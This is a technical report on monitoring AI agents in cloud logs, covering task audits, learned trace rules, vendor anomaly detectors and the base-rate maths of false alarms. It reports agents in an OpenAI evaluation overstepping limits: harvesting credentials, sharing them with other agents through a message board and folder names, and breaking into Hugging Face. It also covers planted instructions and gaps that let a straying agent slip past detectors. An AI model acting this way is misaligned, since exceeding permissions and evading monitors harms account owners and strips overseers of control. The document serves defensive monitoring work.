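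| Version of the audit | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks flagged | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| List of permitted tools only | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments, with lookups exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |
| Full audit | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |

Most of the protection comes from the simple list of tools. The required order of steps causes the most false alarms, since agents often do legitimate work in an order that differs from the plan. Exempting calls that only look up the user's own data removed many false alarms and let no additional attacks reach their harmful step. At least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool missing from the plan, so even a check based on the task can wrongly flag legitimate work that was not foreseen.

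Shavit also had a reasoning model review flagged calls. In the version that exempted lookups, the model cleared 7 of 28 harmless calls and none of 226 harmful ones, taking about 3.6 seconds per call. Shavit does not claim to outperform a simpler defence included with AgentDojo, in which a model selects the relevant tools before the agent starts. That defence allowed 6.5% of attacks and did not reduce the number of tasks completed.

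These rates may not carry over to current agents. Replay results hold only if a blocked agent does not look for another route, which is a poor assumption after the events of July. Shavit ran a live test on the newer GPT-5.2, but the agent did not follow the planted instructions in any of 20 runs, so the audit had nothing to prevent. The benchmark also contains no agents that overstep without planted instructions, as OpenAI's did.

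The study includes a direct comparison with anomaly detection. Shavit built a behavioural fingerprint for each of twelve simulated principals from how often they used each tool, how varied their arguments were and how their calls were spaced in time. The detector compared a principal's last 20 calls with that fingerprint. With thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless calls, the two methods detected these shares of the calls involved in misuse:

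| Simulated misuse | Fingerprint from earlier sessions | Task audit (tools and arguments) |
|---|---|---|
| Another person takes over partway through a session | 24.2% | 5.3% |
| The principal's behaviour changes gradually | 12.8% | 5.0% |
| Planted instructions add calls to an ordinary session | 7.2% | 76.2% |

Random guessing would score 5%, and the audit does no better on a takeover, because the impostor sets new tasks and the agent's calls fit them. The fingerprint does somewhat better, since the impostor's habits differ, but it is poor at detecting a few planted calls in an otherwise normal session. Feeding the audit's score into the fingerprint made it worse at detecting takeovers and gradual change. Shavit suggests tying the plan to a principal's standing role, so that an impostor's tasks would themselves look out of place, but has not tested this.

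The word "unintended" is also ambiguous when an impostor uses someone's account, because the impostor intends the calls but the rightful user does not. A task audit assumes that whoever wrote the request owns the task, so an organisation has to verify the requester's identity by other means.

### Rules learned from tool-call traces

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) derives its rules from past behaviour rather than from the request. The system records which tools an agent calls, in what order, and with what inputs and outputs. It doesn't need access to the agent's instructions or reasoning.

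One of the TraceAegis test agents directs patients to hospital departments. From normal traces, TraceAegis learns that the agent looks up the symptoms before contacting any department and can contact two departments in either order. TraceAegis splits each trace into short units that follow this structure. A language model then summarises when each unit occurs, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

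The first check tests whether the steps in a new trace follow a familiar order. A trace fails this check if the agent contacts a department before looking up the symptoms. If the order is familiar, a second check tests whether the content makes sense. A trace in which the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the first check but fails the second.

The benchmark covers this clinic agent and one that files purchase requests, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each. With the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, TraceAegis found 97.0% of the abnormal clinic traces and 93.3% of the abnormal purchasing traces. Without the learned rules, the same model found 77.7% and 49.0%. TraceAegis had a precision of 92.7% for the clinic agent and 94.0% for the purchasing agent, slightly lower than the model alone. With the weakest of the five models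 tested, TraceAegis found only 71.3% of the abnormal purchasing traces, so the method depends a good deal on the model it uses.

The published figures are consistent with a test that used equal numbers of normal and abnormal traces. If so, the GPT-OSS-120B version flagged about 23 of 300 normal clinic traces, or 8%. Shavit's full audit flagged 40% of harmless AgentDojo tasks, but the two rates do not show which method is better, because the clinic agent follows a fixed workflow while AgentDojo's tasks vary widely.

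Liu and colleagues also tried the system on an agent in production at a technology company, where an internal team staged attacks. The system identified 132 of 140 altered sequences, including one in which the agent wrote its report before verifying the results. They describe this as an accuracy of 94.3%, but it is a detection rate, which does not measure false alarms.

TraceAegis shares the main weakness of other baselines. By design, new traces can add relationships between tools to its model but cannot remove those already learned. If someone included a run with a message board among the normal traces, TraceAegis would keep accepting that pattern until an engineer rebuilt the model from clean data.

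### What each method can observe

| Method | Forbidden | Unusual | Unintended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access check | Yes | No | No |
| Anomaly detector on a role's log | Only if the log includes refusals | Yes | Only if the call is also unusual |
| Comparison with the stated task | Only if the reviewer also has the policy | No | Yes, as far as the request settles it |
| TraceAegis | Only if refusals appear in the traces | Yes, in the order and content of tool calls | Partly, when an action clashes with its inputs |

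Only the comparison with the task addresses intention directly, but it relies on what the owner wrote, which may omit much of what the owner wanted. The comparison is easier when an agent has separate tools with narrow purposes. AgentDojo's agents choose among 11 to 28 such tools, so a plan can leave out `send_email`. OpenAI's research containers could give an agent a command shell, and a plan that permits the shell permits almost anything the agent can type into it. The audit would then depend on its conditions for the arguments, which Shavit's plans left open for 61% of their goals.

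## How anomaly detectors for role activity work

Comparing a call with the task requires a record of the task, and a security team may not have one. A log of the role's calls is easier to obtain. Detectors of five common designs can work from such a log, and commercial products often combine them:

| Design | Input | Computation | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | One call | Test it against a written condition | Alert with a preset severity | Flags authorised administration |
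| First-seen rule | One call and the role's recent history | Check whether the role has done this before | Alert on the first occurrence | Flags legitimate new work |
| Volume threshold | Number of calls in a period | Compare it with the usual number | Alert above a limit | Flags busy days and misses slow misuse |
| Probability model | One call and the role's past counts | Estimate how likely the call is | Score, with an alert above a cut-off | Gives harmless and harmful novelties the same score |
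| Sequence rule | Several weak signals | Check whether they belong together | One alert covering all of them | Misses steps spread over several identities |

### Fixed rules on sensitive calls

The simplest detector looks for a particular call that its author considers dangerous. Google Cloud's *Persistence* documents one for AI agents that grant sensitive roles. It searches Google's audit log for changes to access policies and sends an alert if an agent has granted a role on Google's list of sensitive roles. The alert's severity is medium or high, depending on the role. In Google's sample alert, an agent has made a user an administrator of stored secrets. Google Cloud's *Discovery* documents a related rule for agents that make unauthorised calls into another project, with a default severity of low.

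A fixed rule has no baseline, so it isn't strictly an anomaly detector, but it works from an agent's first day. Google's rule needs the log to identify the caller as an agent. Its alerts have a field for the agent's own principal, which includes the deployed agent's ID. The rule would presumably not match if an agent used a person's credentials.

GuardDuty also has fixed rules, including one that assigns medium severity to any call that turns off logging for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role* covers four calls that create a place for an agent to run, such as a code interpreter or a browser, and attach a role to it. Anyone who can attach a powerful role this way can run code with that role's permissions. CloudTrail logs these four calls by default, but not the later data-plane calls that use the new resource,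 so the rule can catch the setup even if the customer isn't logging the use.

If a company builds an agent to manage staff accounts, a fixed rule may send an alert each time the agent does its job. The company can exempt the agent, but then the rule won't catch its mistakes either. A fixed rule also misses any activity its author didn't include. For example, it would miss an agent that reads ten thousand customer files, because that agent makes none of the calls described above.

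### First-seen rules

A first-seen rule sends an alert when a value, or a combination of values, appears for the first time within a set period. Elastic calls these new terms rules, and they can combine up to three fields, according to its *New terms rules*. Elastic's rule for agent roles used outside their runtime combines two fields, the role and the service, and uses a seven-day baseline period.

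If the lookback period is shorter than a month, a legitimate monthly task can look new every time it runs. For example, if an agent's role contacts a billing service only on the first day of the month, the rule has no record of the previous visit and sends another alert. A longer period would prevent this, but an old call would then prevent alerts about new calls to the same service for longer.

The choice of fields also affects which requests trigger alerts. Once a role has called Secrets Manager for one approved password, the rule raises no alert when the role requests any other password, as long as the role calls the service at least once a week. Adding the secret's name as a third field would distinguish these requests, but the rule would then raise an alert for each new secret.

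The rule also applies only to roles whose names begin with "AgentCore-" or contain "BedrockAgentCore". Elastic advises customers to adjust this filter to match their own naming scheme. Without that adjustment, the rule would not apply to an agent role named `report-writer`.

Google Cloud lists detectors for AI services that appear to follow the same design, including one for new API methods and one for new geographical locations.

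### Volume thresholds

Misuse can consist entirely of calls that are each normal on their own, such as reading a file. A detector with a volume threshold looks for this misuse by counting the calls. GuardDuty does this for S3, Amazon's file storage service, which keeps files in containers called buckets. According to AWS's *Finding details*, GuardDuty counts the read calls made over the past 24 hours by one identity to the affected bucket, by the same identity to all buckets, and by everyone to the affected bucket. It compares this activity with usual behaviour.

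GuardDuty's AI Protection feature includes a similar check on calls to AI models. It learns how many tokens (short pieces of text) each identity sends and receives on average. According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types*, GuardDuty sends this alert only when a high volume coincides with other unusual signals. The alert is meant to catch attackers who run up a customer's bill, and its default severity is low. Detectors can also count refusals. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists excessive permission denials among the activities its detectors look for.

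Suppose agents using the `report-writer` role read about 200 files a day in total, and the detector raises an alert above 400. The quarterly report requires reading 600 files in a day, which triggers a false alarm. An agent that copies 100 extra customer files a day stays below the threshold and can copy 10,000 files in 100 days. Lowering the threshold to 250 would catch the copying, but it would also flag days when the company launches a few more agents than usual.

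### The rarity score

A probability model gives each call a score instead of a yes or no. One standard score is minus the logarithm of the call's estimated probability:

score(call) = −log₂ P(call | role)

P(call | role) is the estimated probability that the role's next call is of this kind. With base-2 logarithms, the score is measured in bits. A call that makes up half of the role's activity scores 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds 1 bit, so a call with a probability of 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits.

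Suppose `report-writer` made 1,000 calls in the past 30 days, counting file access, and the organisation's services offer 200 kinds of call. The simplest way to estimate the probability of each kind is to divide its count by 1,000. But when an agent requests a password for the first time, the estimate is zero and the score is infinite. Every new kind of call gets this same score, so the model cannot rank one against another or weigh it against other evidence.

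Smoothing solves this by adding a small number, α, to the count of every kind of call, including those the role has never made:

P(call | role) = (count + α) / (1,000 + 200α)

With α = 1, the password request has an estimated probability of 1 in 1,200 and scores 10.2 bits. The scores for four kinds of call are:

| Call | Count in 30 days | Score without smoothing | Score with α = 1 | Score with α = 0.1 |
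|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 900 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Save a file | 90 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| List users | 10 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Request a password | 0 | Infinite | 10.2 | 13.3 |

Smoothing hardly changes the scores of familiar calls, but the score of a new call depends heavily on α. If the alert cut-off is 12 bits, the same password request triggers an alert with α = 0.1 but not with α = 1. Engineers therefore have to choose α and the cut-off together, ideally by testing them on past logs.

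The score also depends on how much history the role has. For a role with no history, every kind of call has a probability of 1 in 200 and scores 7.6 bits. With a cut-off of 10 bits, the model can't send an alert about a new role until the role has made 824 calls if α = 1, or 83 calls if α = 0.1.

A rarity score measures how unusual a request is, not how dangerous it is, so the first request for a password and the first request for a list of time zones both score 10.2 bits. The score also falls with repetition. The second password request scores 9.2 bits, so a detector with a cut-off of 10 wouldn't flag it, even if the first request had been misuse.

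### GuardDuty's anomalous-behaviour findings

GuardDuty uses a machine-learning model to evaluate every API request in an account and identify anomalous ones that are associated with attackers' techniques. Requiring that association should remove many harmless unusual requests, such as one for the list of time zones. AWS's documentation lists the factors the model considers but gives no formula, so the rarity score may only approximate the model's calculation.

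AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty introduces new machine learning capability* (2021) claimed that the approach reduced alerts about suspicious user behaviour by over 50% compared with anomaly detection alone. The figure is AWS's own, and the reduction is an improvement only if most of the alerts removed were false alarms.

The model compares a call with the past activity of the identity and of the whole account, using factors such as the operation, location, network operator, client software, user type and bucket. An alert shows which of these were unusual. It can also list up to 20 calls that the identity and the account usually make, labeled by how often each occurs. The labels range from "rare", for calls made less than once a month, to "frequent", for calls made at least once a week.

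AWS refers to a "training period" but does not give its length. AWS's *GuardDuty RDS Protection* describes a learning period of up to two weeks for the part of GuardDuty that monitors database logins, during which a new database may have no anomaly findings. That figure may not apply to role activity. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty FAQs* states that GuardDuty considers only activity after the customer turns it on, so supplying old logs can't shorten the wait.

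Many of these factors are suited to detecting stolen credentials, since a thief often connects from a different network with different software. A hosted agent that strays from its task usually keeps the same network and software, so the model can judge only by the operation and its target. AI Protection's finding about unusual model calls has the same limitation, because a straying agent might show none of the three triggers AWS gives as examples: a new network address, new client software and an AI model that the identity has never called.

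### Rules that join weak signals

A sequence rule looks for several signals that mean little separately. GuardDuty's attack sequence findings, for example, combine what AWS calls "weak signals", each of which can be a single call or an earlier GuardDuty finding. The alert lists the reasons for concern, such as a call that attackers often use or a network that is new for the user, and shows the events on a timeline.

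A security team could write a simple version for `report-writer`, a rule that sends an alert if one session lists the account's users, requests a password the role has never requested before and then creates a new access key, all within an hour. The refund agent took only the first two steps, so the rule would not have flagged it. An agent that also created a key would have gone well beyond checking refund totals.

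Assuming that signals are independent can make such a combination seem rarer than it is. If three independent signals each appear in 1% of sessions, all three appear together in one session in a million. But an agent that meets an obstacle often tries several unusual things in a row. If each signal makes the next one 50% likely, the combination appears in one session in 400. Adding up the rarity scores of a session's calls causes the same problem, because the sum is valid only if the calls are independent.

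The rule also has to connect related steps across sessions. OpenAI's agents posted credentials to a message board for other agents, so one run could use a credential that another had found. A rule that follows a single session would not connect the two steps. Google Cloud has detectors for unusual chains of delegation between service accounts, the identities that programs use, but agents that exchange a password in a folder name leave no such chain.

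### Microsoft's detections for agent identities

Microsoft Entra, the company's system for managing identities and access, can give an AI agent an identity of its own. Microsoft lists six risk detections for these identities:

- The agent accesses resources it doesn't usually access.
- The agent signs in more often than usual.
- The agent tries and fails to access a resource for which it has no authorisation.
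- The agent signs in on behalf of a user whom Microsoft already considers at risk.
- The activity matches a known pattern of attack.
- An administrator confirms that someone has compromised the agent.

The first two use a baseline. The third covers refusals, which Elastic's rule for agent roles ignores. All six run after the event, and Microsoft says such detections can take up to 48 hours to appear in its reports.

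Microsoft says the system determines a baseline for an agent's normal activity but doesn't say how long this takes. For ordinary application identities, it says a detection takes between 2 and 60 days to learn how an application signs in. The detection compares properties such as the network address, country, client software, target resource and credential type. Microsoft warns that a sign-in after an authorised configuration change might trigger the detection.

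The risk levels in this system refer to compromise. For user accounts, Microsoft defines them as its confidence that an unauthorised party knows the credentials. This definition fits badly when an agent oversteps by itself, because nobody has stolen its credentials. An analyst who checks only for theft could reasonably close the resulting alert as a false alarm.

How an administrator closes an alert affects later alerts. Marking an agent as safe tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity, while dismissing the risk tells it to keep flagging that activity. Dismissal is the more cautious choice for an agent whose tasks change, since access that was appropriate for one task may not be for the next.

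### CrowdStrike's graph model

*Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security company CrowdStrike, tested a more elaborate model, a graph neural network, on CloudTrail logs. This type of model learns from the connections between things as well as from their individual properties. The study used 60 days of logs from each of five organisations, with 4.9 million to 38.5 million events per organisation.

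The graph has a node for each account and each resource, such as a storage bucket. Each event is an edge that links the account that made the call to the resource it concerned. The edge records the time, the service and action, any error, whether the client software is rare, and known security risks of the action, such as exposing credentials. If a caller used a role, the software tries to trace the account behind it through access keys and session names. If a single service launches many agent runs, this tracing could merge them into one node.

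The researchers left out events that didn't name a resource in the standard field. This may exclude some of the identity-related calls that matter most for privilege alerts, since a request to list all users, for example, doesn't concern any single resource.

The model processes events in chronological order. For each node, it keeps a memory, which is a numerical summary of the node's past events. To score an event, it combines the memories of the account and the resource with information about their neighbours in the graph, then produces a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means the event resembles earlier ones, and a score near 0 means it is anomalous. Nandan and colleagues stress that the score is not a calibrated probability. A score of 0.01 does not mean a chance of 1 in 100, so taking its logarithm would not produce a true rarity score.

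Training needs examples of unlikely events, which the researchers generated automatically. For every real event, they created two that had not happened, one linking the account to a resource it had never used and one linking the resource to an account that had never used it. The model learned to give real events a score near 1 and invented ones a score near 0.

If an account had received many refusals during the weeks covered by the training data, an ordinary model would learn to treat refusals as normal. The researchers therefore lowered the target score for training events with errors, depending on severity, and for those with unlikely client software. The model learned to score these events as suspicious however common they were.

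A second model does not use resource data and learns only which types of event each account usually produces. Organisations routinely create new resources, and each one could cause a burst of false alarms in the first model. The second model reduces these because it still treats an account's usual types of event as normal when they involve a new resource.

The system adapts without retraining. It adds new accounts and resources as nodes and updates their memories after each batch of events, so repeated events come to look normal even if they never appeared in the training data. This reduces alerts, but it also makes an unwanted call less likely to be flagged when an agent repeats it. The correction for suspicious events offers little protection if the call succeeds and comes from ordinary software, as with the notes that OpenAI's agents left in Artifactory.

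The researchers trained on the first 95% of each log and tested on the remaining three days or so. For comparison, they wrote a simple set of rules that added points for rare resources, services and actions, for errors, and for bursts of more than 50 events in five minutes. An agent that makes one call a second would pass that burst limit within a minute. A cloud security expert then reviewed every alert from both systems. Added up over the five organisations, the ratings were:

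| Expert's rating | Alerts from the graph model | Alerts from the simple rules |
|---|---|---|
| No security risk | 942 | 3,282 |
| Low | 114 | 75 |
| Medium | 6 | 1 |
| High or critical | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 1,066 | 3,358 |

The graph model produced about a third as many alerts as the rules, but ten of its alerts were rated medium or higher, compared with one from the rules. Seven of those ten came from a single organisation, where the graph model sent more alerts than the rules did (22 against 4). Overall, about 88% of the graph model's alerts described no security risk.

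The study's summary describes a reduction to about one alert an hour "from thousands generated by traditional methods", but the results don't support the figure of thousands. Even in the largest organisation, the simple rules produced 2,578 alerts in about three days, or roughly 36 an hour. Thousands an hour does match the number of events in the log, which was about 12,000 an hour.

The most serious alerts concerned accounts that made destructive calls and used third-party software to connect storage buckets to Windows computers as network drives. Most medium-severity alerts involved people changing or deleting logging policies through a browser. The model missed one event that the simple rules caught, in which a person deleted a storage bucket by hand. The same account had used that bucket several times shortly before, and the model treated the deletion as a repeat.

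These findings may not carry over to agents. Nandan and colleagues describe the model as good at separating routine automation from suspicious human activity, but an agent's calls are automated whether they are routine or suspicious. Unusual client software was also part of the evidence in the most serious alerts, and an agent that acts outside its task may still use its usual client.

Nobody could count the attacks the model missed. Of about 1.2 million test events, the expert reviewed only those that at least one of the two systems had flagged. If 100 of the remaining events had been malicious, the published results would be the same. Labelling every event would have been too expensive, and the researchers could keep the data only for a limited time. They recommend that users of the system check a random sample of unflagged events regularly. The sample would have to be large, though. If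 one event in 10,000 is malicious, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no malicious events.

### How agents disrupt a baseline

A new agent has no history, and many agents don't run long enough to build one. OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory had been running only five days when agents began breaking into Hugging Face, so a detector that needed two weeks of history from the new store could not have sent an alert during the breach.

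An established baseline can suddenly go out of date when a company replaces the model behind an agent or adds one sentence to its instructions. If the refund agent were told to "always check the totals at the source", for example, every run would then request the billing password. An analyst reading the log would see the sudden change in behaviour but not its cause. A routine model upgrade could also set off GuardDuty's AI Protection, because the identity would be calling a model it had never called before. Resetting the baseline after each change would avoid such alerts, but the agent would again have no history.

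When many tasks share a role, one agent's routine calls hide another agent's unusual ones. Suppose 20 of the role's 1,000 calls had been password requests, all from a few agents whose job is to check accounts. The refund agent's first password request would then score 5.8 bits instead of 10.2. This score is lower than the one for listing users, so a cut-off low enough to catch the request would also flag ordinary lookups.

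The score would still be 5.8 bits if those 20 requests from the learning period had been misuse. CrowdStrike's correction helps when misuse leaves evidence such as a refused request, but an agent with overly broad permissions may never have a request refused. A team could have someone review the log from the learning period before the detector uses it, but the reviewer would also lack information about the tasks.

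### Separate roles and peer groups

Giving each task its own role keeps one task's normal activity from masking anomalies in another's. Its greatest benefit may be that it blocks requests a task should not make. If the role for refund reports has no permission to read passwords, the service rejects any attempt to read them, and nobody has to notice an anomaly in time. However, someone must write and maintain a permissions policy for every task, and the launcher must select the right role for each run. Unforeseen work that needs other permissions will also fail until an administrator widens the policy.

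Splitting a role also gives each baseline less history. If 20 tasks share the 1,000 calls equally, each new role has a history of 50 calls. With α = 1, a call that the role has never made scores 8.0 bits, compared with 10.2 under the shared role. A team that splits its roles therefore has to lower the cut-off or wait longer for a useful baseline.

A peer-group baseline fills this gap with the history of similar roles. Let q be the call's share of all calls by the peer group, N the number of calls the role itself has made, and m the weight given to the peers, expressed as a number of calls. The estimate becomes:

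P(call | role) = (count + m × q) / (N + m)

Suppose 20 other reporting roles have made 20,000 calls, including 18,000 file reads and 10 password requests. On a new role's first day, reading a file scores 0.2 bits and requesting a password scores 11.0. Without the peer data, both would score 7.6. As the role makes more calls, its own history gradually outweighs the peer data. If m is 100 and the role has made 900 calls, 45 of them approved password requests, the next password request scores 4.5 bits.

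Some products already make such comparisons. GuardDuty compares a call with the usual activity of the whole account, which is a very broad peer group, and CrowdStrike's model uses information from neighbouring nodes. A narrower group usually gives better estimates, but someone has to define it and revise it as tasks change. If an accounting agent is grouped with the reporting agents, its password requests make password requests by the reporting agents look more normal.

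Agents also tend to fail together, which weakens the comparison with peers. A hundred copies of one model may well discover the same shortcut on the same day, which is unlikely among a hundred employees. In OpenAI's evaluation, each agent's natural peers were the other agents taking the same test. Many of them also used the message board, so an agent that posted a note would have looked ordinary. Comparing it with agents running a different model or doing a different task would have been more likely to expose it, but such agents also differ in many harmless ways, and each difference could trigger a false alarm.

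## False alarms when misuse is rare

A detector can flag a very small share of harmless calls and still produce mostly false alarms, because harmless calls vastly outnumber misuse. Precision, the share of alerts triggered by real misuse, therefore depends on how common misuse is as well as on how good the detector is.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

Three quantities determine precision:

- The base rate, P(M), is the share of calls that are misuse. All other calls are harmless, and their share is P(H).
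- The detection rate, P(A | M), is the share of misuse calls that set off an alert.
- The false-alarm rate, P(A | H), is the share of harmless calls that set off an alert.

Bayes' rule combines them into the probability that a call is misuse, given that it set off an alert:

P(M | A) = P(M) × P(A | M) / [P(M) × P(A | M) + P(H) × P(A | H)]

The numerator is the share of all calls that are misuse and set off an alert, and the denominator is the share of all calls that set off an alert, whether or not they are misuse.

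Suppose an organisation's agents make 2,000,000 calls a day, of which 20 are misuse. A detector catches 90% of the misuse and flags 0.01% of the harmless calls. It sends 18 true alerts and about 200 false ones, so its precision is 18/218, or 8.3%. Catching all 20 misuse calls would raise the precision only to 9.1%.

For a precision of 50%, the detector can send no more than 18 false alerts a day. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall to 18/1,999,980, or 0.0009%, about one harmless call in 111,000. The table shows how strongly precision depends on this rate:

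| Harmless calls flagged | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 18 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 18 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 111,000 | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 18 | 90% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare intrusions are. Its hypothetical example is a small computer installation that has 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson believed that a security officer would learn to ignore alarms if too few were real, even if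 there were few enough to investigate them all.

The invented detector is better than at least one real one. CrowdStrike's graph model raised 942 harmless alerts on about 1.2 million test events, a false-alarm rate of at least 0.08%, since one alert could cover several events. Its precision was 12% if every alert with some security risk counts as misuse, but 1% if only those of medium risk or higher do.

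### Calls that come in groups

The calculation gives correct long-run averages even when calls influence one another, but few days will be close to the average. A detector that averages 200 false alerts a day might send 20 on most days and several thousand on a day when someone changes an agent's instructions.

Misuse comes in bursts too. Hugging Face recovered more than 17,000 events from the July intrusion. If an attack of that size fell on one day of the invented example and the detector still caught 90% of the calls, it would send about 15,300 true alerts and 200 false ones, a precision of 99%. But the calls in one attack resemble each other, so a detector might well catch nearly all of them or nearly none. Rarity is a bigger problem for detecting small acts of misuse and the first few calls of a large attack, when stopping the attack would do the most good.

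Grouping calls into sessions changes the number of items analysts review. Suppose the 2,000,000 calls belong to 20,000 sessions, the 20 misuse calls fall in four of them, and the detector catches at least one in each. If the 200 false alerts all fall in different sessions, analysts have 204 sessions to review, and the precision per session is only 2%. If the false alerts fall ten to a session, analysts have 24 sessions to review, and the precision is 17%. The detector is the same in both cases, so a vendor's precision figure means little unless the vendor says whether it counts calls or sessions.

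### Harmless causes of unusual agent activity

Some of the causes of false alarms are peculiar to agents, or much more common among them than among employees and fixed programs:

| Cause | What the log might show | What could confirm that it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Retries | The same failed call, dozens of times in a minute | A service outage or an expired credential |
| Exploration after an error | Searches for users, roles or folders that the role has never listed | The error message and the agent's task |
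| A new tool | The role's first call to a service | A record that someone approved the tool |
| A changed prompt | The same new call in many runs at once | The history of the agent's instructions |
| Parallel copies | A surge in calls under one role | The number of runs the launcher started |
| An authorised security test | Scans, password searches and attempts to gain access | The written scope of the test |

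These causes can compound. If one harmless prompt edit leads 100 copies of an agent to make an unfamiliar call, and each copy retries it three times, the log will contain 400 unusual calls.

Exploration is probably the hardest cause to judge, because helpful and harmful exploration begin with the same calls and differ only at the next step. After a failed login, an agent that lists the available roles may be looking for the right one to request, or for any credential that works, as in one incident Anthropic described.

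The closest large-scale measurements are of network alerts, not agents. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million alerts from one monitoring tool at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois between 2018 and 2022. The tool produced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% were associated with successful attacks. Of the alerts from 2020 to 2022, the researchers classed about 27% as failed attacks and at least 49% as benign triggers, meaning that the rule correctly matched activity that had a legitimate explanation.

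Penetration tests, in which outside companies attack a network with its owner's permission, produced 2.7 million of the 7.1 million benign triggers. Internal security scans added about 195,000. Both figures cover only the tests that the centre could identify. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the centre's security team had set up.

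### Why security tests make real alerts easy to dismiss

An alert is informative only if misuse is more likely than harmless activity to set it off. Bayes' rule can express this in terms of odds:

odds of misuse after the alert = odds before × P(A | M) / P(A | H)

In the invented example, an alert is 9,000 times as likely for a misuse call as for a harmless one. An alert therefore raises the odds of misuse from about 1:100,000 to 9:100, which corresponds to the precision of 8.3%.

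Suppose that agents are taking an authorised hacking test and that 5% of the runs go beyond their assigned targets. An alert about network scanning appears in 90% of those runs, but also in 60% of the runs that stay within bounds. The alert is only 1.5 times as likely in a run that is out of bounds, so it raises the probability that a run is out of bounds from 5% to about 7%. The test itself explains most of these alerts, but an analyst can't close a case for that reason, because a run that had gone out of bounds could be explained the same way. OpenAI's staff may have faced this problem on 27 June, when they let a run continue after an alert about a port sweep.

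A more specific alert can solve much of the problem. Suppose the detector alerts only on scans of addresses outside the test's written scope, and such scans occur in 90% of the runs that have strayed but in only 0.1% of the others. One alert then raises the probability of a strayed run from 5% to 98%. This requires someone to write down the permitted targets, accounts and networks before the test starts, and to give responders access to that record.

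### Alert load and dismissal

Security operations centres, the teams that review an organisation's alerts, leave many alerts uninvestigated, though surveys differ on the share. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a 2026 Ponemon Institute survey in which the average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* puts the uninvestigated share at 28% on average, with a median of 22%. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) puts it at nearly half, citing SANS's own survey from the previous year.

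Vendors paid for or published all three documents. Crogl, which commissioned the Ponemon survey, sells an AI platform for security teams. Respondents may also disagree about whether a quick look counts as an investigation. The figures are reasonable evidence that the backlog is common, but poor evidence of its size.

Prophet Security reports that a thorough investigation takes about 75 minutes on average, which helps explain the backlog. At that pace, investigating the 218 daily alerts in the invented example would take 272 hours, or 34 eight-hour shifts, to find 18 real cases.

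Analysts therefore look for shortcuts. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites earlier research in which analysts learned to ignore whole classes of alert that harmless local activity usually explained, and describes this as rational. Ignoring a class saves time on average, but analysts then miss any real case in it. "Agent contacts a new service" could easily become such a class in a company that often gives its agents new tools.

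Low precision may also make people worse at judging the alerts they read. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which 52% of the training alarms were real for some participants and 12% were real for others. All participants then judged a set in which 32% of the alarms were real. The 12% group missed more threats and raised more false alarms.

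For the field study *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from that centre. The employees judged 83% of cases correctly but could rarely give a correct justification. The sample is small, but the finding matters for alerts about agents, because a colleague can't check a dismissal later if nobody recorded a sound reason for it.

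### Behavioural context and permission risks

If analysts can investigate only some alerts, the order in which they see them matters. *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (Elsharkawy, October 2026) tested whether information about a caller's behaviour improves the ranking of risky permission changes. The study used 534 staged cases from an AWS test account, including granting administrator rights, exposing stored secrets and removing limits on a role.

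The central test used 207 matched pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same permissions and cloud environment, but the behaviour was ordinary in one and suspicious in the other. Elsharkawy compared three models that predicted how urgently an analyst should review a case. The first used only the permissions, the second also used the environment, and the third used both of these plus behaviour recorded in CloudTrail.

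The model with behavioural data ranked the suspicious case higher in 200 of the 207 pairs. The model that used only permissions necessarily gave both cases in each pair the same score. In one pair, someone attached an administrator policy to an identity. The behavioural model scored this 16.3 when the caller used an established role, the usual web console and a second login factor. It scored it 24.1 when the caller used unfamiliar software and no second factor, after failed attempts to list the account's identities.

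Behavioural data helped less with the longer review queues. The test set contained 30 high-priority cases, and the models placed this many of them near the top:

| Length of the review queue | Permissions only | Permissions and environment | Permissions, environment and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| 25 cases | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| 50 cases | 23 | 30 | 28 |

A team with time for 50 cases would have found all 30 without the behavioural data, but only 28 with it.

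The study's main weakness is its measure of success. An algorithm, rather than analysts, assigned the priorities treated as correct, based partly on unfamiliar logins and the timing of activity. A model given behavioural data has an obvious advantage in predicting those priorities. The study shows that a model can learn this scoring scheme, but not that the scheme matches what experienced analysts would investigate first.

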